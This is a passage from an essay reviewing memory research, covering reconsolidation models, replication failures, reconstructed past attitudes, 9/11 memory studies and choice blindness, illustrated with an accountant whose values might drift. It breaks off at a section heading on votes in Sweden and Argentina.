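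If her colleague said that, she might correct her memory of the meeting, or she might decide he was thinking of a different one. Gershman and colleagues built their theory around this kind of choice. In their model, the brain groups events by "latent causes", hidden states of the world that would explain them. A rat that has heard a tone with a shock has one cause in memory. When the tone comes without a shock, either the old cause is still at work and the rat should adjust its expectations, or there is a new cause and the rat should form a second memory, leaving the first intact.

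The model weighs these possibilities with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence:

P(old | event) = P(event | old) × P(old) ÷ (P(event | old) × P(old) + P(event | new) × P(new))

P(old) is the probability, before the event, that the old cause is active. P(event | old) is the probability of the event if the old cause is active. The terms for "new" mean the same for a cause the animal hasn't met before. If there are several old causes, the sum in the brackets includes one product for each.

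The model then changes the old memory by an amount that depends on both the answer and the surprise:

change = learning rate × P(old | event) × prediction error

This example uses invented numbers and simplifies the model by replacing its bell-shaped curves with plain probabilities. Suppose P(old) is 0.8 and P(new) is 0.2. A new cause carries no expectations, so the probability of a shock under it is 0.5. The learning rate is also 0.5. Three rats hear the tone, expect a shock with different degrees of confidence, and receive none.

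| Rat's expectation of a shock | P(no shock, if old cause) | P(old cause, given no shock) | Drop in expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.14 |

For the second rat, the calculation gives 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for the old cause and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for a new one, so the probability that the old cause is active is 0.32 ÷ 0.42 = 0.76. This rat's memory changes most. The first rat is sure that the old cause is active but has almost nothing to correct. The third rat is so surprised that it attributes the event to a new cause and largely keeps its old expectation. This would explain why strong memories resist change and why a medium-sized surprise works best.

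The model accounts for a memory's age through P(old). Each past event adds 1/t to the old cause's weight, where t is the number of days since the event, while a new cause always has the same weight. Suppose the rats had three training trials one day ago and a new cause has a weight of 0.75. The old cause then has a weight of 3, which gives the 0.8 used above (3 ÷ 3.75). After thirty days its weight is 0.1, and P(old) falls to 0.12. The same surprise that lowered the second rat's expectation by 0.23 would then lower it by 0.03.

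Gershman and colleagues also use the model to explain a strange result. If rats hear the tone once without a shock, wait between ten minutes and an hour, and then hear it many times without a shock, their fear tends to stay away. If they hear all the tones in one session, or wait six hours after the first, it tends to come back. In the model, the brain uses a short gap to go over the first surprising tone several times. Each pass slightly lowers the old expectation of a shock, so the later tones fit the old cause better and change the old memory too. This explanation requires only ordinary learning and a judgement about which events belong together, not a special reconsolidation process. But several laboratories have failed to reproduce the result. The model can account for two of the failures, one with a 29-day-old memory and one in which the researchers changed rooms.

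Gershman and colleagues' equations represent a protein blocker by weakening the old memory in proportion to the probability that the old cause is active. A reminder that goes exactly as expected makes that probability very high, so the drug should weaken the memory most in that case. But the volunteers who always received a shock, and received one again at the reminder, kept their fear. The model is therefore a better account of how new information changes a memory than of why a drug needs a surprise to work.

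### Tests on people

Some experiments on people's memories of events have found what reconsolidation theory predicts. *Controlling unwanted memories* describes a study by Hupbach and colleagues, who asked people to learn twenty objects and, two days later, twenty more. Those who had been reminded of the first list later mixed objects from the second into it. In *New Episodic Learning Interferes with the Reconsolidation of Autobiographical Memories* (2009), Schwabe and Wolf asked people to recall neutral and emotional experiences from their own lives and then memorise a story. A week later, they remembered less about the neutral experiences but not about the emotional ones. Learning the story without recalling anything first had no effect. The accountant's memory of refusing her manager is presumably emotional.

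Attempts to repeat such findings have often failed. One influential study reported that learning a second finger-tapping sequence made people worse at the first only if they had performed the first one just beforehand. Hardwicke, Taqi and Shanks (2016) tried to reproduce this in seven experiments, some close copies and others variations, and found no evidence in any of them that recall had made the memory vulnerable. *Susceptibility of consolidated procedural memory to interference* likewise concludes that interference with a motor skill doesn't depend on people having just used it.

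*Modification of episodic memories by novel learning* (van Schie, van Veen and colleagues, 2017) reports a failed replication of a study by Wichert and colleagues. That study had found that only people who recalled old pictures and then learned new ones were worse at recognising the old ones. In the replication, 96 students saw sixty pictures. A week later, some recalled these pictures, some learned sixty new ones, some did both and some stayed at home. The next day, all of them had to pick out the original pictures from a larger set. The table gives the results, where accuracy is the percentage of original pictures recognised minus the percentage of others wrongly accepted.

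| What students did after a week | Accuracy | Original pictures recognised | Second-set pictures wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled old pictures, learned new ones | 64.0% | 71.9% | 11.7% |
| Only learned new ones | 66.0% | 74.2% | 13.1% |
| Only recalled old ones | 73.2% | 79.5% | 6.3% |
| Neither | 76.4% | 82.0% | 5.1% |

Learning new pictures clearly lowered accuracy, by about ten points among students who hadn't recalled the old pictures (76.4 against 66.0) and about nine among those who had (73.2 against 64.0). If recall had opened the memories to change, the drop should have been much larger among the students who had recalled them. The simplest explanation is that students confused two similar sets of pictures, which requires no change to the stored memory of the first set. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the comparison between the two groups that learned new pictures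 slightly favoured reconsolidation, by a factor of two.

*Demarcating the boundary conditions of memory reconsolidation* (Stemerding, Stibbe and colleagues, 2022) repeated the 2014 experiment on surprise in the same laboratory, with 91 people and only small changes. The researchers used pictures of coloured fractals instead of a spider and a gun, and told participants more plainly that a shock would follow every second showing. As before, everyone took propranolol after seeing the picture once, twice or four times without a shock. The researchers expected that on the third day, only the people who had experienced one surprise would not startle more at the shock picture than at a safe one.

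None of the three groups startled more at the shock picture than at the safe one on the first trial, which makes the result hard to interpret. The other two groups were meant to show fear unaffected by the drug, but they showed no difference between the pictures that the drug could have removed. The difference was probably missing because people had begun to startle more at the safe picture, not less at the shock picture. After three unannounced shocks, it returned in all three groups. Stemerding and colleagues conclude that the treatment probably failed, but that they can't properly test their original prediction. An online catalogue of replications, FORRT's *Prediction error demarcates the transition from retrieval, to reconsolidation, to new learning*, lists this as the only replication of the 2014 study and gives its outcome as "failed", without mentioning the problem with the comparison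 groups.

Another experiment from the laboratory avoided that problem. Gerlicher, Verweij and Kindt (2022), in *Better, worse, or different than expected*, taught 60 people to expect a shock to the wrist or ankle when they saw a particular picture. At the reminder, one group received the usual shock, another no shock and a third a shock in the other place. All took propranolol. The next day, all three groups still startled more at the shock picture than at the safe one, to a similar degree. People had learned the fear, and the drug didn't remove it, even when the missing shock had surprised them. The study had no placebo group, though, so it can't show whether the drug had a smaller effect in every group.

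### What the failures mean

Defenders of reconsolidation have several replies. Kindt argues that it occurs only under narrow conditions. A reminder that differs too little from the original experience only produces recall, while one that differs too much leads to limbo or new learning, and the right amount depends on what the person learned before. Gerlicher and colleagues suggest that fractals may produce weaker fears than spiders, so that omitting even one shock makes the reminder too different. Kim and colleagues argue that memories of events and facts involve many more brain areas than a simple fear does, and that a disturbance after recall may not reach enough of them.

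These replies may be right, but they make the theory difficult to test. Researchers can't observe a memory becoming unstable in a living person, so they infer it from memory loss a day later. When there is no loss, they can always say that the reminder was wrong. Asking people how much they expect a shock partly addresses this problem, because a fall in expectation suggests that the reminder surprised them. Stemerding and colleagues looked separately at the 13 people in their one-surprise group whose expectations had fallen, and found no sign of the predicted effect there either. The sample is small, but this finding counts against blaming the overall result entirely on a lack of surprise.

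Selective publication may also be a problem. After failing to make rats forget a fear by reminding them of it, Schroyens, Sigwald and colleagues (2021), in *Reactivation-Dependent Amnesia for Contextual Fear Memories*, found signs of selective publication in research on the effect. This is compatible with the robust average that Carneiro and colleagues calculated, since an average of published experiments will be too high if laboratories don't publish their failures. Some of the successes also have rival explanations. Kiley and Parks (2022), in *Mechanisms of Memory Updating*, found that people mixed new material into old memories only when their mood was the same at learning, reminder and test. The mixing might therefore depend on being in a similar state each time rather than on restabilisation.

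Results from patients are mixed. A recent review, *Mapping memory at scale*, contrasts encouraging studies of propranolol in healthy volunteers with inconsistent trials in post-traumatic stress disorder. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of propranolol in the prevention and treatment*, which covers seven trials, notes that in one prominent trial patients on placebo improved about as much as those on the drug. In *Re-encountering the phobic cue within days after a reconsolidation intervention*, 69 people with a spider phobia briefly faced a tarantula and then took propranolol or a placebo. Some faced spiders again two days later and others only after four weeks. The researchers concluded that an early second encounter was crucial for a lasting reduction in fear. If so, the reminder and the drug may not be enough on their own, and part of the benefit may come from what people learn when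 they face a spider again.

The animal evidence makes it likely that some memories become vulnerable after some reminders. In people, the effect is unreliable, and nobody can yet predict when it will occur.

### Recall also strengthens memories

But trying to remember something also makes it easier to remember later, even if nobody says whether the answer was right. Psychologists call this the testing effect, or retrieval practice, and teachers and students rely on it. Gershman and colleagues describe it as well established.

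Experiments that look for damage after recall sometimes find this benefit. In *Post-retrieval Distortions of Self-Referential Negative Memory*, people learned material by imagining that it concerned themselves. Those who had a reminder followed by new material later recalled more things that hadn't been there. Those who had only the reminder remembered the original better than those who received new material, with or without a reminder. In van Schie and colleagues' study, students who did an extra round of recall gained nothing from it, scoring 73.2% against 76.4% for those who stayed at home. But all the students had already practised recalling the pictures on the first day, and the study wasn't designed to measure a benefit.

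Strengthening and reconsolidation may be connected. *Repeated Labilization-Reconsolidation Processes Strengthen Declarative Memory in Humans* describes an experiment by Jonathan Lee in which a second training session strengthened a rat's fear only if the memory had first become unstable. On this view, a memory has to become unstable before it can be strengthened or changed. Gershman and colleagues' model offers another explanation: a reminder makes the old cause seem current again, which makes the memory easier to retrieve for a while. That would predict a temporary benefit, as some experiments on weak fears have found.

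Even the 2000 experiment doesn't support the claim, often made in popular accounts, that people rewrite a memory every time they recall it. The rats that heard the reminder and received no drug were still afraid the next day. Their memories may have become unstable and stabilised again, but there was no sign of a change in what they had learned. Other animals and people kept their memories even with a drug, as long as the reminder contained no surprise. Recall can let new information alter a memory, but it can also preserve the memory, so we can't infer much about how far a stored memory has changed from how often someone has told the story. Stories can still change over the years for other reasons, such as people fitting the past to their present selves.

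Human recall therefore differs both from an AI agent reading its notes and from software that rewrites every note it retrieves, as some designs inspired by reconsolidation might.

### Fear, craving and values

A conditioned fear links a particular cue to a particular outcome, such as a tone to a shock, and reconsolidation treatments have similarly narrow effects. When researchers train a rat to fear two tones separately and remind it of only one, a drug affects only the fear of that tone. A value such as honesty applies across many situations, such as reporting a company's accounts or commenting on a friend's haircut, and no single cue represents all of them. Even if a treatment changed the accountant's memory of her manager's office, we would have no particular reason to expect her to start lying to her friends.

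The treatments also seem to change only part of a memory. In Kindt's successful experiments, propranolol reduced the startle response, measured as a blink at a loud noise, but people still remembered the shocks and expected them as much as before. By analogy, the accountant might think about the meeting without her heart racing and still believe that signing false figures is wrong. Schwartz's definition ties values to feelings, so a treatment that dulled the feeling might in time make the value matter less to her. A weaker startle response is not evidence of that, so researchers would have to measure what she gave up to be honest.

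None of the experiments above measured people's values. The closest evidence concerns drug cravings, which at least involve what people want. Noël describes a study in which patients recovering from heroin addiction saw drug-related cues ten minutes before extinction training, and had weaker cravings in response to such cues for up to 180 days. Taking propranolol after a reminder has also reduced craving in people addicted to cocaine and other drugs. But the reductions have not always lasted, and one study found no effect on relapse among smokers. Noël writes that it is also unknown whether changing one form of memory for an event, such as a habit or a bodily response, alters the others.

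A craving differs from a value, and in addiction the two often conflict. Noël describes people who relapse despite wanting to control their drug use. A treatment that weakens the craving may help them act on what already mattered to them without changing their values. Similarly, if a drug had removed the accountant's panic about the rent, she might have found it easier to refuse her manager without any change in how highly she ranked honesty.

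## How memories are fitted to the present self

A person's account of the past can change even if the stored memory doesn't. Whenever the accountant describes the meeting with her manager, she doesn't remember some of the details, such as who spoke first or exactly what she was thinking. She fills the gaps, usually without noticing, based on what she knows now and what she wants the story to achieve. Psychologists call this reconstruction. It happens during remembering, so it doesn't require reconsolidation.

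The Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett made the idea famous in *Remembering* (1932). Bartlett had people read "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American story, and write it out from memory about fifteen minutes later, then again after weeks, months or years. Their versions grew shorter and more like the stories the readers were used to. Canoes became boats. The ghosts puzzled English readers, who tended to leave them out or explain them rationally. Once someone's version had taken shape, its outline often persisted in later ones.

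Bartlett's readers were adjusting a stranger's story to fit what they knew. People may do the same with their own former opinions.

### Remembering what one used to think

Researchers can check people's memory of a past opinion only if they recorded the opinion at the time. *Stability and change in political attitudes* (Markus, 1986) used an American panel that began in 1965 with high-school seniors and their parents. Interviewers returned in 1973 and 1982, and in 1982 they also asked people what positions they had held in 1973 on issues such as aid to minorities and the legalisation of marijuana. On the whole, the recalled positions matched people's 1982 answers better than their actual 1973 answers. In other American panels from the 1970s, people made large errors in recalling which party they used to support, even if they were highly interested in politics.

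In 1989, the psychologist Michael Ross proposed that because people can't look up an old attitude, they start from their present one and ask whether they have any reason to think it has changed. They answer using an implicit theory, an everyday belief about which personal qualities are stable and what causes change. Most people assume their political views are fairly constant, so they conclude that their past views were much like their present ones.

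Ross's account also predicts the opposite error: people who expect to have changed should remember their past selves as more different from their present selves than they really were. Ross and a colleague tested this with students who wanted to take a study skills course. All of them rated their skills, and then some took the course while others stayed on a waiting list. Afterwards, those who had taken it remembered their original skills as worse than they had rated them at the time, while those on the waiting list showed no such bias. The course didn't raise the students' grades, so those who took it apparently saw an improvement because they remembered their earlier skills as worse.

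So the accountant's memory could err in either direction. If she thinks people's principles don't change, she may forget that she used to be relaxed about expenses. If she tells the story that the meeting made her honest, she may remember her younger self as less honest than she was. A story about change isn't necessarily more accurate than one about constancy, though it can sound more candid.

A more recent study followed 602 American voters from the 2016 primaries to the presidential inauguration. Lubag (2023), in *2016 election study uncovers surprising unconscious memory shifts among voters*, reports that people often reshaped their memories to match their current opinions without knowing it. Those who had changed their mind about a candidate remembered their earlier opinion as closer to the new one than it had been. Lowenthal and Loewenstein (2001) surveyed voters twice and found that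 they underestimated both how much their positions would change and, afterwards, how much they had changed.

But some of these errors may not be errors of memory. Zaller and Feldman (1992) point out that two surveys can't distinguish a real change of attitude from random fluctuation in people's answers, and they cite analyses of longer panels in which almost all the instability was random. Suppose a voter usually rates a candidate 5 out of 10. She gives a 3 in the first survey because she has just watched a bad interview, and a 5 in the second. When she is then asked what she thought at the time of the first survey, she says 5. A researcher would record that her opinion changed and that she revised her memory to hide the change, but she has described her usual opinion correctly. Looking only at people whose answers changed makes the problem worse, because that group will include many people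 whose first answer was unusual for them.

This weakens the evidence from political panels but doesn't eliminate it. The study-skills experiment is harder to explain this way, since the waiting-list students' ratings were presumably just as noisy and their memories weren't biased. None of these studies measured values, though. Lowenthal and Loewenstein note that the political scientist Philip Converse found "symbolic" attitudes to be much more stable than others. If values resemble symbolic attitudes, there may be less change for people to misremember.

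### How errors settle into a story

Memories of past attitudes may keep shifting to match present ones, but memories of events seem to follow a different pattern. The best long-term evidence comes from research on memories of the attacks of 11 September 2001. *A Ten-Year Follow-Up of a Study of Memory for the Attack* (Hirst, Phelps and colleagues, 2015) surveyed people within about ten days of the attacks and again after roughly one, three and ten years. It asked six questions about how each person had heard the news, including where they were, what they were doing, whom they first talked to and how they felt. It also asked about public facts, such as where President Bush was.

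About a tenth of the people who answered the first survey, 202 in all, completed all four. Hirst and colleagues counted an answer to a personal question as consistent if it matched the person's answer in the first survey. They could check whether answers about public facts were true.

| Time since the attacks | Personal answers matching the first survey | Bush's location correct: later saw *Fahrenheit 9/11* | Bush's location correct: didn't see it |
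|---|---|---|---|
| First weeks | – | 89% | 90% |
| 1 year | 63% | 59% | 62% |
| 3 years | about 57% | 90% | 80% |
| 10 years | about 60% | 87% | 80% |

Most of the forgetting happened in the first year. The personal answers became slightly less consistent between the first and third years and showed no reliable change between the third and tenth. At ten years, only 24% of people had at most one inconsistency among their six answers.

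By then, people were largely repeating their own errors. One participant first wrote that she was sitting in her office when she heard. A year later she remembered standing on the street, and in the third and fourth surveys she again placed herself outside, near the office. Another said in the first survey that she heard the news from the *Today* show, but in the other three she said a girl in her dormitory told her. At ten years, 43% of the inconsistent answers repeated an inconsistent answer from the third year. People who had given the same wrong answer after one and three years were far more likely to give it again than to return to their original answer.

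These mistakes look more like real moments remembered at the wrong time than like inventions. The woman may well have stood on the street later that morning. Hirst and colleagues suggest that an error that makes sense can become a lasting part of a person's story. They can't be sure the first reports were accurate, but a report made within days is a better guide than one made a year later.

People corrected their memories of public facts more readily because they had something to check them against. Michael Moore's film *Fahrenheit 9/11* came out three months before the third survey and included a long shot of Bush in a classroom, just after an aide had told him about the attack. The table shows that accuracy recovered afterwards, most of all among people who saw the film. Even those who didn't see it improved, probably because the scene was so widely discussed. Ordinary people have no such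 film to check their memories of where they were. The accountant's nearest equivalent is the colleague who was also at the meeting, and if she loses touch with him, her version may never be corrected.

In *Neural Correlates of Reactivation and Retrieval-Induced Distortion* (2012), Bridge and Paller tracked errors from one recall to the next under tighter control. Twelve people learned where 180 pictured objects belonged on a screen, practising each until they placed it within 3.9 centimetres of the right spot twice in a row. The next day, they placed 120 of the objects from memory, without learning whether they were right. On the third day, they placed all 180. Of the objects they had also placed on the second day, 69% ended up nearer to where they had put them that day than to the right spot.

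Recalling the locations also helped people remember them. On the third day, people placed objects they had moved on the second day more accurately than objects they hadn't seen on the second day. So recall can improve a memory overall while also preserving a particular mistake. In *Neural mechanisms of reactivation-induced updating that enhance and distort memory*, St Jacques, Olm and Schacter (2013) studied both effects with photographs from a museum tour.

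It is harder to show that the second day's recall caused the third day's error. If someone's memory of an object's location had already shifted left by the second day, they would place it too far left on both days, even if recalling it had no effect. Bridge and Paller also recorded electrical activity from the scalp on the second day. Signals more than 0.7 seconds after an object appeared predicted how close people's placement of it on the third day would be to their placement on the second. They interpret this as a sign of the memory updating, which is plausible, but it is a correlation from twelve people. Either way, the accountant's last telling will probably predict her next one better than the meeting itself does.

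### Reasons may fade faster than events

People's values are more likely to show in why they acted than in where they were standing, so it matters which parts of a memory last. *Long-Term Memory for the Terrorist Attack of September 11* (Cuc, Hirst and colleagues, 2009), an earlier report on the 11 September surveys, found that people remembered their emotional reactions less well than where they had heard the news and from whom.

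*The relationship between hippocampal subfield volumes and autobiographical memory persistence* (Barry, Clark and Maguire, 2020) reports a similar result in ordinary life. Sixteen people each described 16 events from their own lives twice, about eight months apart, using photographs as reminders. The total number of details about the events barely changed, but people mentioned fewer of their thoughts and feelings from the time. The sample was small, the memories were mostly happy, and people had seldom thought about them in between. Someone who often retells a story may remember her reasons better if the story includes them.

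Memories of painful personal news may also last better than memories of public news. *Flashbulb Memories in the Communication of the Diagnosis of Visual Impairment* describes mothers who recalled, ten years apart, how a doctor had told them about their child's condition. Just over half gave the same account almost word for word, and most of the others kept the same meaning. When the doctor had been tactless, the accounts always matched. The accountant's meeting also happened to her personally, so she may well remember the manager's request accurately. But she might remember his words perfectly and still be wrong about her own motive for refusing, whether it was principle or fear of getting caught.

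### Remembering one's own bad behaviour

If people remember their past in ways that suit their present selves, they should be especially likely to misremember their own wrongdoing. Maryam Kouchaki and Francesca Gino argued in 2016 that this happens, and called it "unethical amnesia". They reported that people remembered their unethical acts less well than other acts, even when the acts were only imagined.

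The finding has not held up well. Stanley, Yang and De Brigard (2018), in *No evidence for unethical amnesia for imagined actions*, argue that it conflates how vivid a memory feels with how accurate it is. A person might remember cheating only dimly and still get every fact right. The first of their three studies of imagined violations, a direct replication attempt with 228 people, failed. FORRT's replication catalogue entry, *Memories of unethical actions become obfuscated over time*, records this attempt and one from 2024 as failures. The failures don't rule out a bias in memory for real wrongdoing, which people have more reason to forget than an imagined act.

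Evidence about real selfishness is somewhat better. *Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions* (Ryan Carlson, Molly Crockett and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments in which 3,190 people divided money between themselves and someone else, then tried to recall how much they had given. They tended to remember giving more than they had, even when they could earn money by remembering correctly. The bias appeared mainly in people who had given less than they considered fair.

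Ordinary forgetting could produce part of this pattern, because someone who gave nothing can only misremember in the generous direction. But the bias disappeared when people didn't feel responsible for the unfair split, which forgetting alone wouldn't explain.

If this result is right, people misremember because they hold the value. Someone with no standard of fairness would have no reason to. The effect resembles the "dismiss" connection in life stories, in which a person admits an act and explains it away, except that here the person forgets part of the act. The accountant could go on valuing honesty while remembering fewer lapses than she committed, so she would overestimate how often she acts on that value.

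### Steadying a value and hiding a change

A revised memory could help to steady the accountant's honesty even if the memory is false. Suppose that in her twenties she cared more about promotion than about accurate figures, and approved some dubious expenses. She now puts honesty first and remembers always having done so. When a client asks her to move a sale into the wrong month, she thinks, "I've never done that sort of thing," and refuses.

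Some evidence suggests that false beliefs about one's past can work like this. In *The cognitive impact of past behavior* (2000), researchers led people to believe that they had unknowingly expressed support for, or opposition to, comprehensive exams. What people thought they had done often influenced whether they decided to do it again. However, an opinion about exams is very different from a central value, and a belief about her record may not be enough if the accountant's next client offers her a large fee.

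Now suppose her values move the other way. She becomes a partner in a firm, and over several years she starts to treat small adjustments as part of keeping clients happy. If she remembered her old reasons clearly, the contrast might bother her. Instead she remembers that she resigned over a serious fraud and never objected to rounding things up. She still remembers the meeting as a time when she stood up for a principle, but the principle she remembers is now narrow enough to permit her present conduct.

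In the second case, she could change a great deal without noticing. In an invented example, she rates the importance of honesty every two years, and her rating falls by one point each time. Each time, her memory of her first rating also moves halfway towards her current one.

| Year | Rating now | Remembered starting rating | Change she notices | Real change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
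| 2 | 8 | 8.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 7 | 7.8 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 6 | 6 | 6.9 | 0.9 | 3 |
| 8 | 5 | 5.9 | 0.9 | 4 |

However long this goes on, the change she notices never reaches one point, because the starting point she remembers keeps falling too. But if her memory had stopped changing after year 2, as memories of 11 September largely did after the first year, she would still remember starting at 8.5. By year 8 she would notice a drop of 3.5 points.

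So the argument depends on whether memories of one's values behave more like recalled attitudes or like stories told many times. The political panels suggest that a recalled attitude can still track a person's present attitude after nine years. But few people would have talked much during those years about the answers they gave an interviewer in 1973. The accountant has told her story many times, and if "I wouldn't put my name to a false figure, however small" has always been part of it, those words may keep her memory of her reasons from shifting. If she has only described the events, she can supply new reasons that suit her present views without making the story sound different.

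Her memory might also do neither of these things. Her values might change for other reasons, such as the habits of her new firm, and her memory might then adjust without affecting what she does next. Researchers could test this by recording how much people will give up to be honest, waiting some years, and then showing a randomly chosen half what they originally did. If a false memory of constancy had been sustaining their present value, learning that they used to behave differently should weaken it. If the memory had been hiding a decline, the reminder might lead some of them to return to their earlier behavior. If their later choices didn't differ from the other half's, the memory had probably adjusted to their values without influencing them.

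A person's feeling of having always cared about the same things is weak evidence that they have. Suppose that 70% of people in the accountant's position have kept their values, and that 95% of those people feel that they have. If memory were accurate, perhaps only 20% of the people who had changed would feel that they hadn't, and the accountant's feeling of continuity would raise the chance that she hadn't changed from 70% to 92%. If memory hides most changes, so that 80% of the people who changed feel that they haven't, her feeling raises the chance only to 73%. These figures are also invented, but they show that the feeling is weaker evidence when more of the people who have changed feel that they haven't, and biased recall increases that share.

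Her confidence wouldn't help much either. After ten years, people in the 11 September study were still very sure of their memories, but their confidence was almost unrelated to how consistent they had been (a correlation of 0.07). *Nonmonotonic recruitment of ventromedial prefrontal cortex during remote memory recall* (Barry, Chadwick and Maguire, 2018) reports that people who had recalled events six times in a brain scanner thought the repetition had changed their memories only moderately (2.61 on a scale from 1 to 5). They may have been right, but if each recall had replaced some detail with a plausible one, they would have had no original to compare it with. The accountant would learn more from her old expense forms, or from the colleague who sat beside her at the meeting.

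## How a record of one's own choice changes a preference

Old expense forms could correct the accountant's memory, but they could also change what she wants. If she finds a form showing that she once chose not to claim a private dinner, she may decide that she has always been careful about expenses, and become more careful. If someone has altered the form, she may draw the wrong conclusion just as easily. Psychologists have studied both situations, mostly with much smaller choices, and researchers have recently run similar experiments on language models.

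### Liking something more after choosing it

The standard test is the free-choice experiment, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956. A person rates a set of items, such as holiday destinations, chooses between two they rated about equally, and then rates everything again. People tend to rate the destination they chose higher than before and the one they rejected lower. Researchers call the difference between these two changes the "spread".

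Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance explains the spread as a response to discomfort. The thought "Oslo is as good as Lisbon" conflicts uncomfortably with "I gave up Oslo", so people come to like Oslo less. In Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, people have little direct access to their preferences and infer them from what they did, much as an onlooker would.

In 2010, Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that a spread would appear even if choosing had no effect on preferences. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, explain why. Ratings are slightly noisy, and a choice gives extra information about what someone likes. Suppose a woman's real liking is 8 for Lisbon and 6 for Oslo, and each rating she gives is randomly one point too high or one point too low. The two cities tie only when she underrates Lisbon and overrates Oslo, giving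 both a 7. She then chooses Lisbon because she likes it more. When she rates them again, the errors are again random, so on average she gives Lisbon 8 and Oslo 6. Lisbon has gained a point and Oslo has lost one, a spread of 2, although her preferences never changed.

The remedy is to have people rate some items twice before they choose between them. Noise still produces a spread (2 again, in the example), but the choice can't have caused it because it comes after both ratings. The effect of choosing is the spread in the usual order minus the spread in this control.

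With these controls, the effect is smaller but still present. Izuma and Murayama pooled four experiments and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier analysis of uncontrolled studies. One of the four, by Tali Sharot and colleagues, avoided the problem in another way. People thought they were choosing between destinations shown for two milliseconds, but the screen showed only nonsense letters. Their choices couldn't reflect their tastes, yet they later gave higher ratings to the destinations they believed they had picked. This suggests that believing one has made a choice may be enough to change a preference.

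### Remembered and forgotten choices

In 2001, Matthew Lieberman and colleagues reported a spread in patients with amnesia who had forgotten their choices, which suggested that choosing changes a preference directly, without any memory of the choice. But the study came before Chen and Risen's criticism and had no suitable control. Izuma and Murayama point out that people in the control order also show a spread, even though they can't remember a choice they haven't made yet.

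Salti, El Karoui and colleagues (2014), in *Cognitive Dissonance Resolution Is Related to Episodic Memory*, added the control and a memory test. They had 48 people rate 120 destinations from 1 to 8. During the second rating, half the people saw a written reminder of each choice, such as "you chose it", with instructions to ignore it. The spread exceeded the control by 0.64 points with the reminder and by 0.25 without it. The people without reminders then took a surprise memory test, and the effect of choosing appeared only for pairs where they could say which destination they had chosen and which they had rejected.

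The effect was more than twice as large with the reminder, which is the closest thing in this research to an agent's note. Some people may just have wanted to look consistent while the label was on the screen.

Salti and colleagues acknowledge that the link with memory is a correlation. Attention may both help people remember a choice and strengthen its effect on their preferences. In a second experiment, 36 people did a distracting letter task after half of their choices. The task cut the share of choices they remembered from 44% to 32% but didn't detectably reduce the effect of choosing. This is some evidence against memory as the cause, although a twelve-point drop in memory may be too small to produce a detectable change in noisy ratings. Again, only remembered choices showed an effect.

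Chammat, El Karoui and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive dissonance resolution depends on episodic memory*, found the same pattern in 20 people in a brain scanner. During the second rating, the left hippocampus, part of a region episodic memory depends on, was more active for remembered choices than in the control, but not for forgotten ones. The team then tested 12 patients with a memory impairment. Like Lieberman's patients, they showed a large spread in the usual order, but for forgotten choices the spread was no larger than in the control.

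The patients correctly recalled 26.8% of their choices, close to the 25% expected from guessing, because each of the two destinations was either chosen or rejected. Many of their "remembered" choices may therefore have been lucky guesses. Chammat and colleagues repeated the analysis with a stricter definition of remembering, which also took account of whether patients felt they remembered, and got the same result. Twelve patients are too few to be conclusive, but Lieberman's finding is no longer good evidence that forgotten choices change preferences.

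If this extends to the accountant, resigning made honesty matter more to her only to the extent that she remembers resigning as her own choice. It may not extend to her, because the experiments use holidays that people like almost equally, where a small shift in preference can decide which one ranks higher. If honesty already mattered far more to her than her salary, the same shift would make little difference.

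### When the record is false

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then secretly handed them the other photograph. People often didn't notice the switch and explained why they preferred the face they had rejected. The researchers called this choice blindness.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, altered people's records of their own moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate their agreement with twelve statements on a scale from 1 to 9. Some people rated general principles, and others rated current issues, such as whether the government should monitor email to fight terrorism. When participants turned back to the first page, a lightly glued slip of paper had come away and exposed statements with the opposite meaning. Someone who had agreed that surveillance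 "ought to be forbidden" now seemed to have agreed that it "ought to be permitted".

Each person read out and explained two reversed answers, and 69% of people missed at least one reversal. People noticed about a third of the reversed principles on the spot and nearly half of the reversed issues. They noticed more often when they had strong opinions, but even when their ratings were at the very ends of the scale, they missed 31% of the reversals. One of the principles was that protecting citizens' personal integrity matters more than promoting their welfare. This ranks one value above another, so choice blindness isn't confined to tastes. Still, some people may never have thought about that question, and agreeing with a statement in a park is a weaker commitment than holding a value.

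Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, tested whether people's attitudes change after they see a false record of their own answers. At Lund University, 140 people marked their agreement with twelve policy proposals on a tablet. The software then showed them four of their answers, two of which it had moved to the opposite side of the scale. Half of the participants only read out their positions, while the others also gave reasons. Participants corrected 48% of the altered answers. They rated the proposals again a few minutes later, and once more after about a week. The table shows how many answers were then on the opposite side from the original.

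| Type of answer | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Altered, and the participant accepted it | 73% | 41% |
| Altered, but the participant corrected it | 10% | 10% |
| Not altered | 11% | 12% |

These figures probably exaggerate the effect, because participants determined which alterations they accepted. They had been less confident in the answers whose alterations they accepted (56 out of 100) than in the ones they corrected (70), and uncertain opinions may drift anyway. Comparing all the altered answers with all the unaltered ones is fairer, since the software picked which to alter at random. By that comparison, altering an answer moved the later opinion by about 13 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale within minutes, and by about 5 after a week. A false record can therefore have a lasting effect, though a small one on average.

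When participants accepted an altered answer, their opinion moved further if they had argued for it, by about 10 extra millimetres at first. Strandberg and colleagues conclude that inventing reasons strengthens the change, and they found the same pattern in a second experiment with 232 people. But in the first experiment, participants who had to give reasons also corrected somewhat more of the alterations (53% against 44%), so the ones they accepted may have involved only their weakest opinions. Across all altered answers, giving reasons made no reliable difference. Giving reasons could plausibly help persuade people that a false record is true, but this comparison can't establish that it does.

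### Votes in Sweden and Argentina

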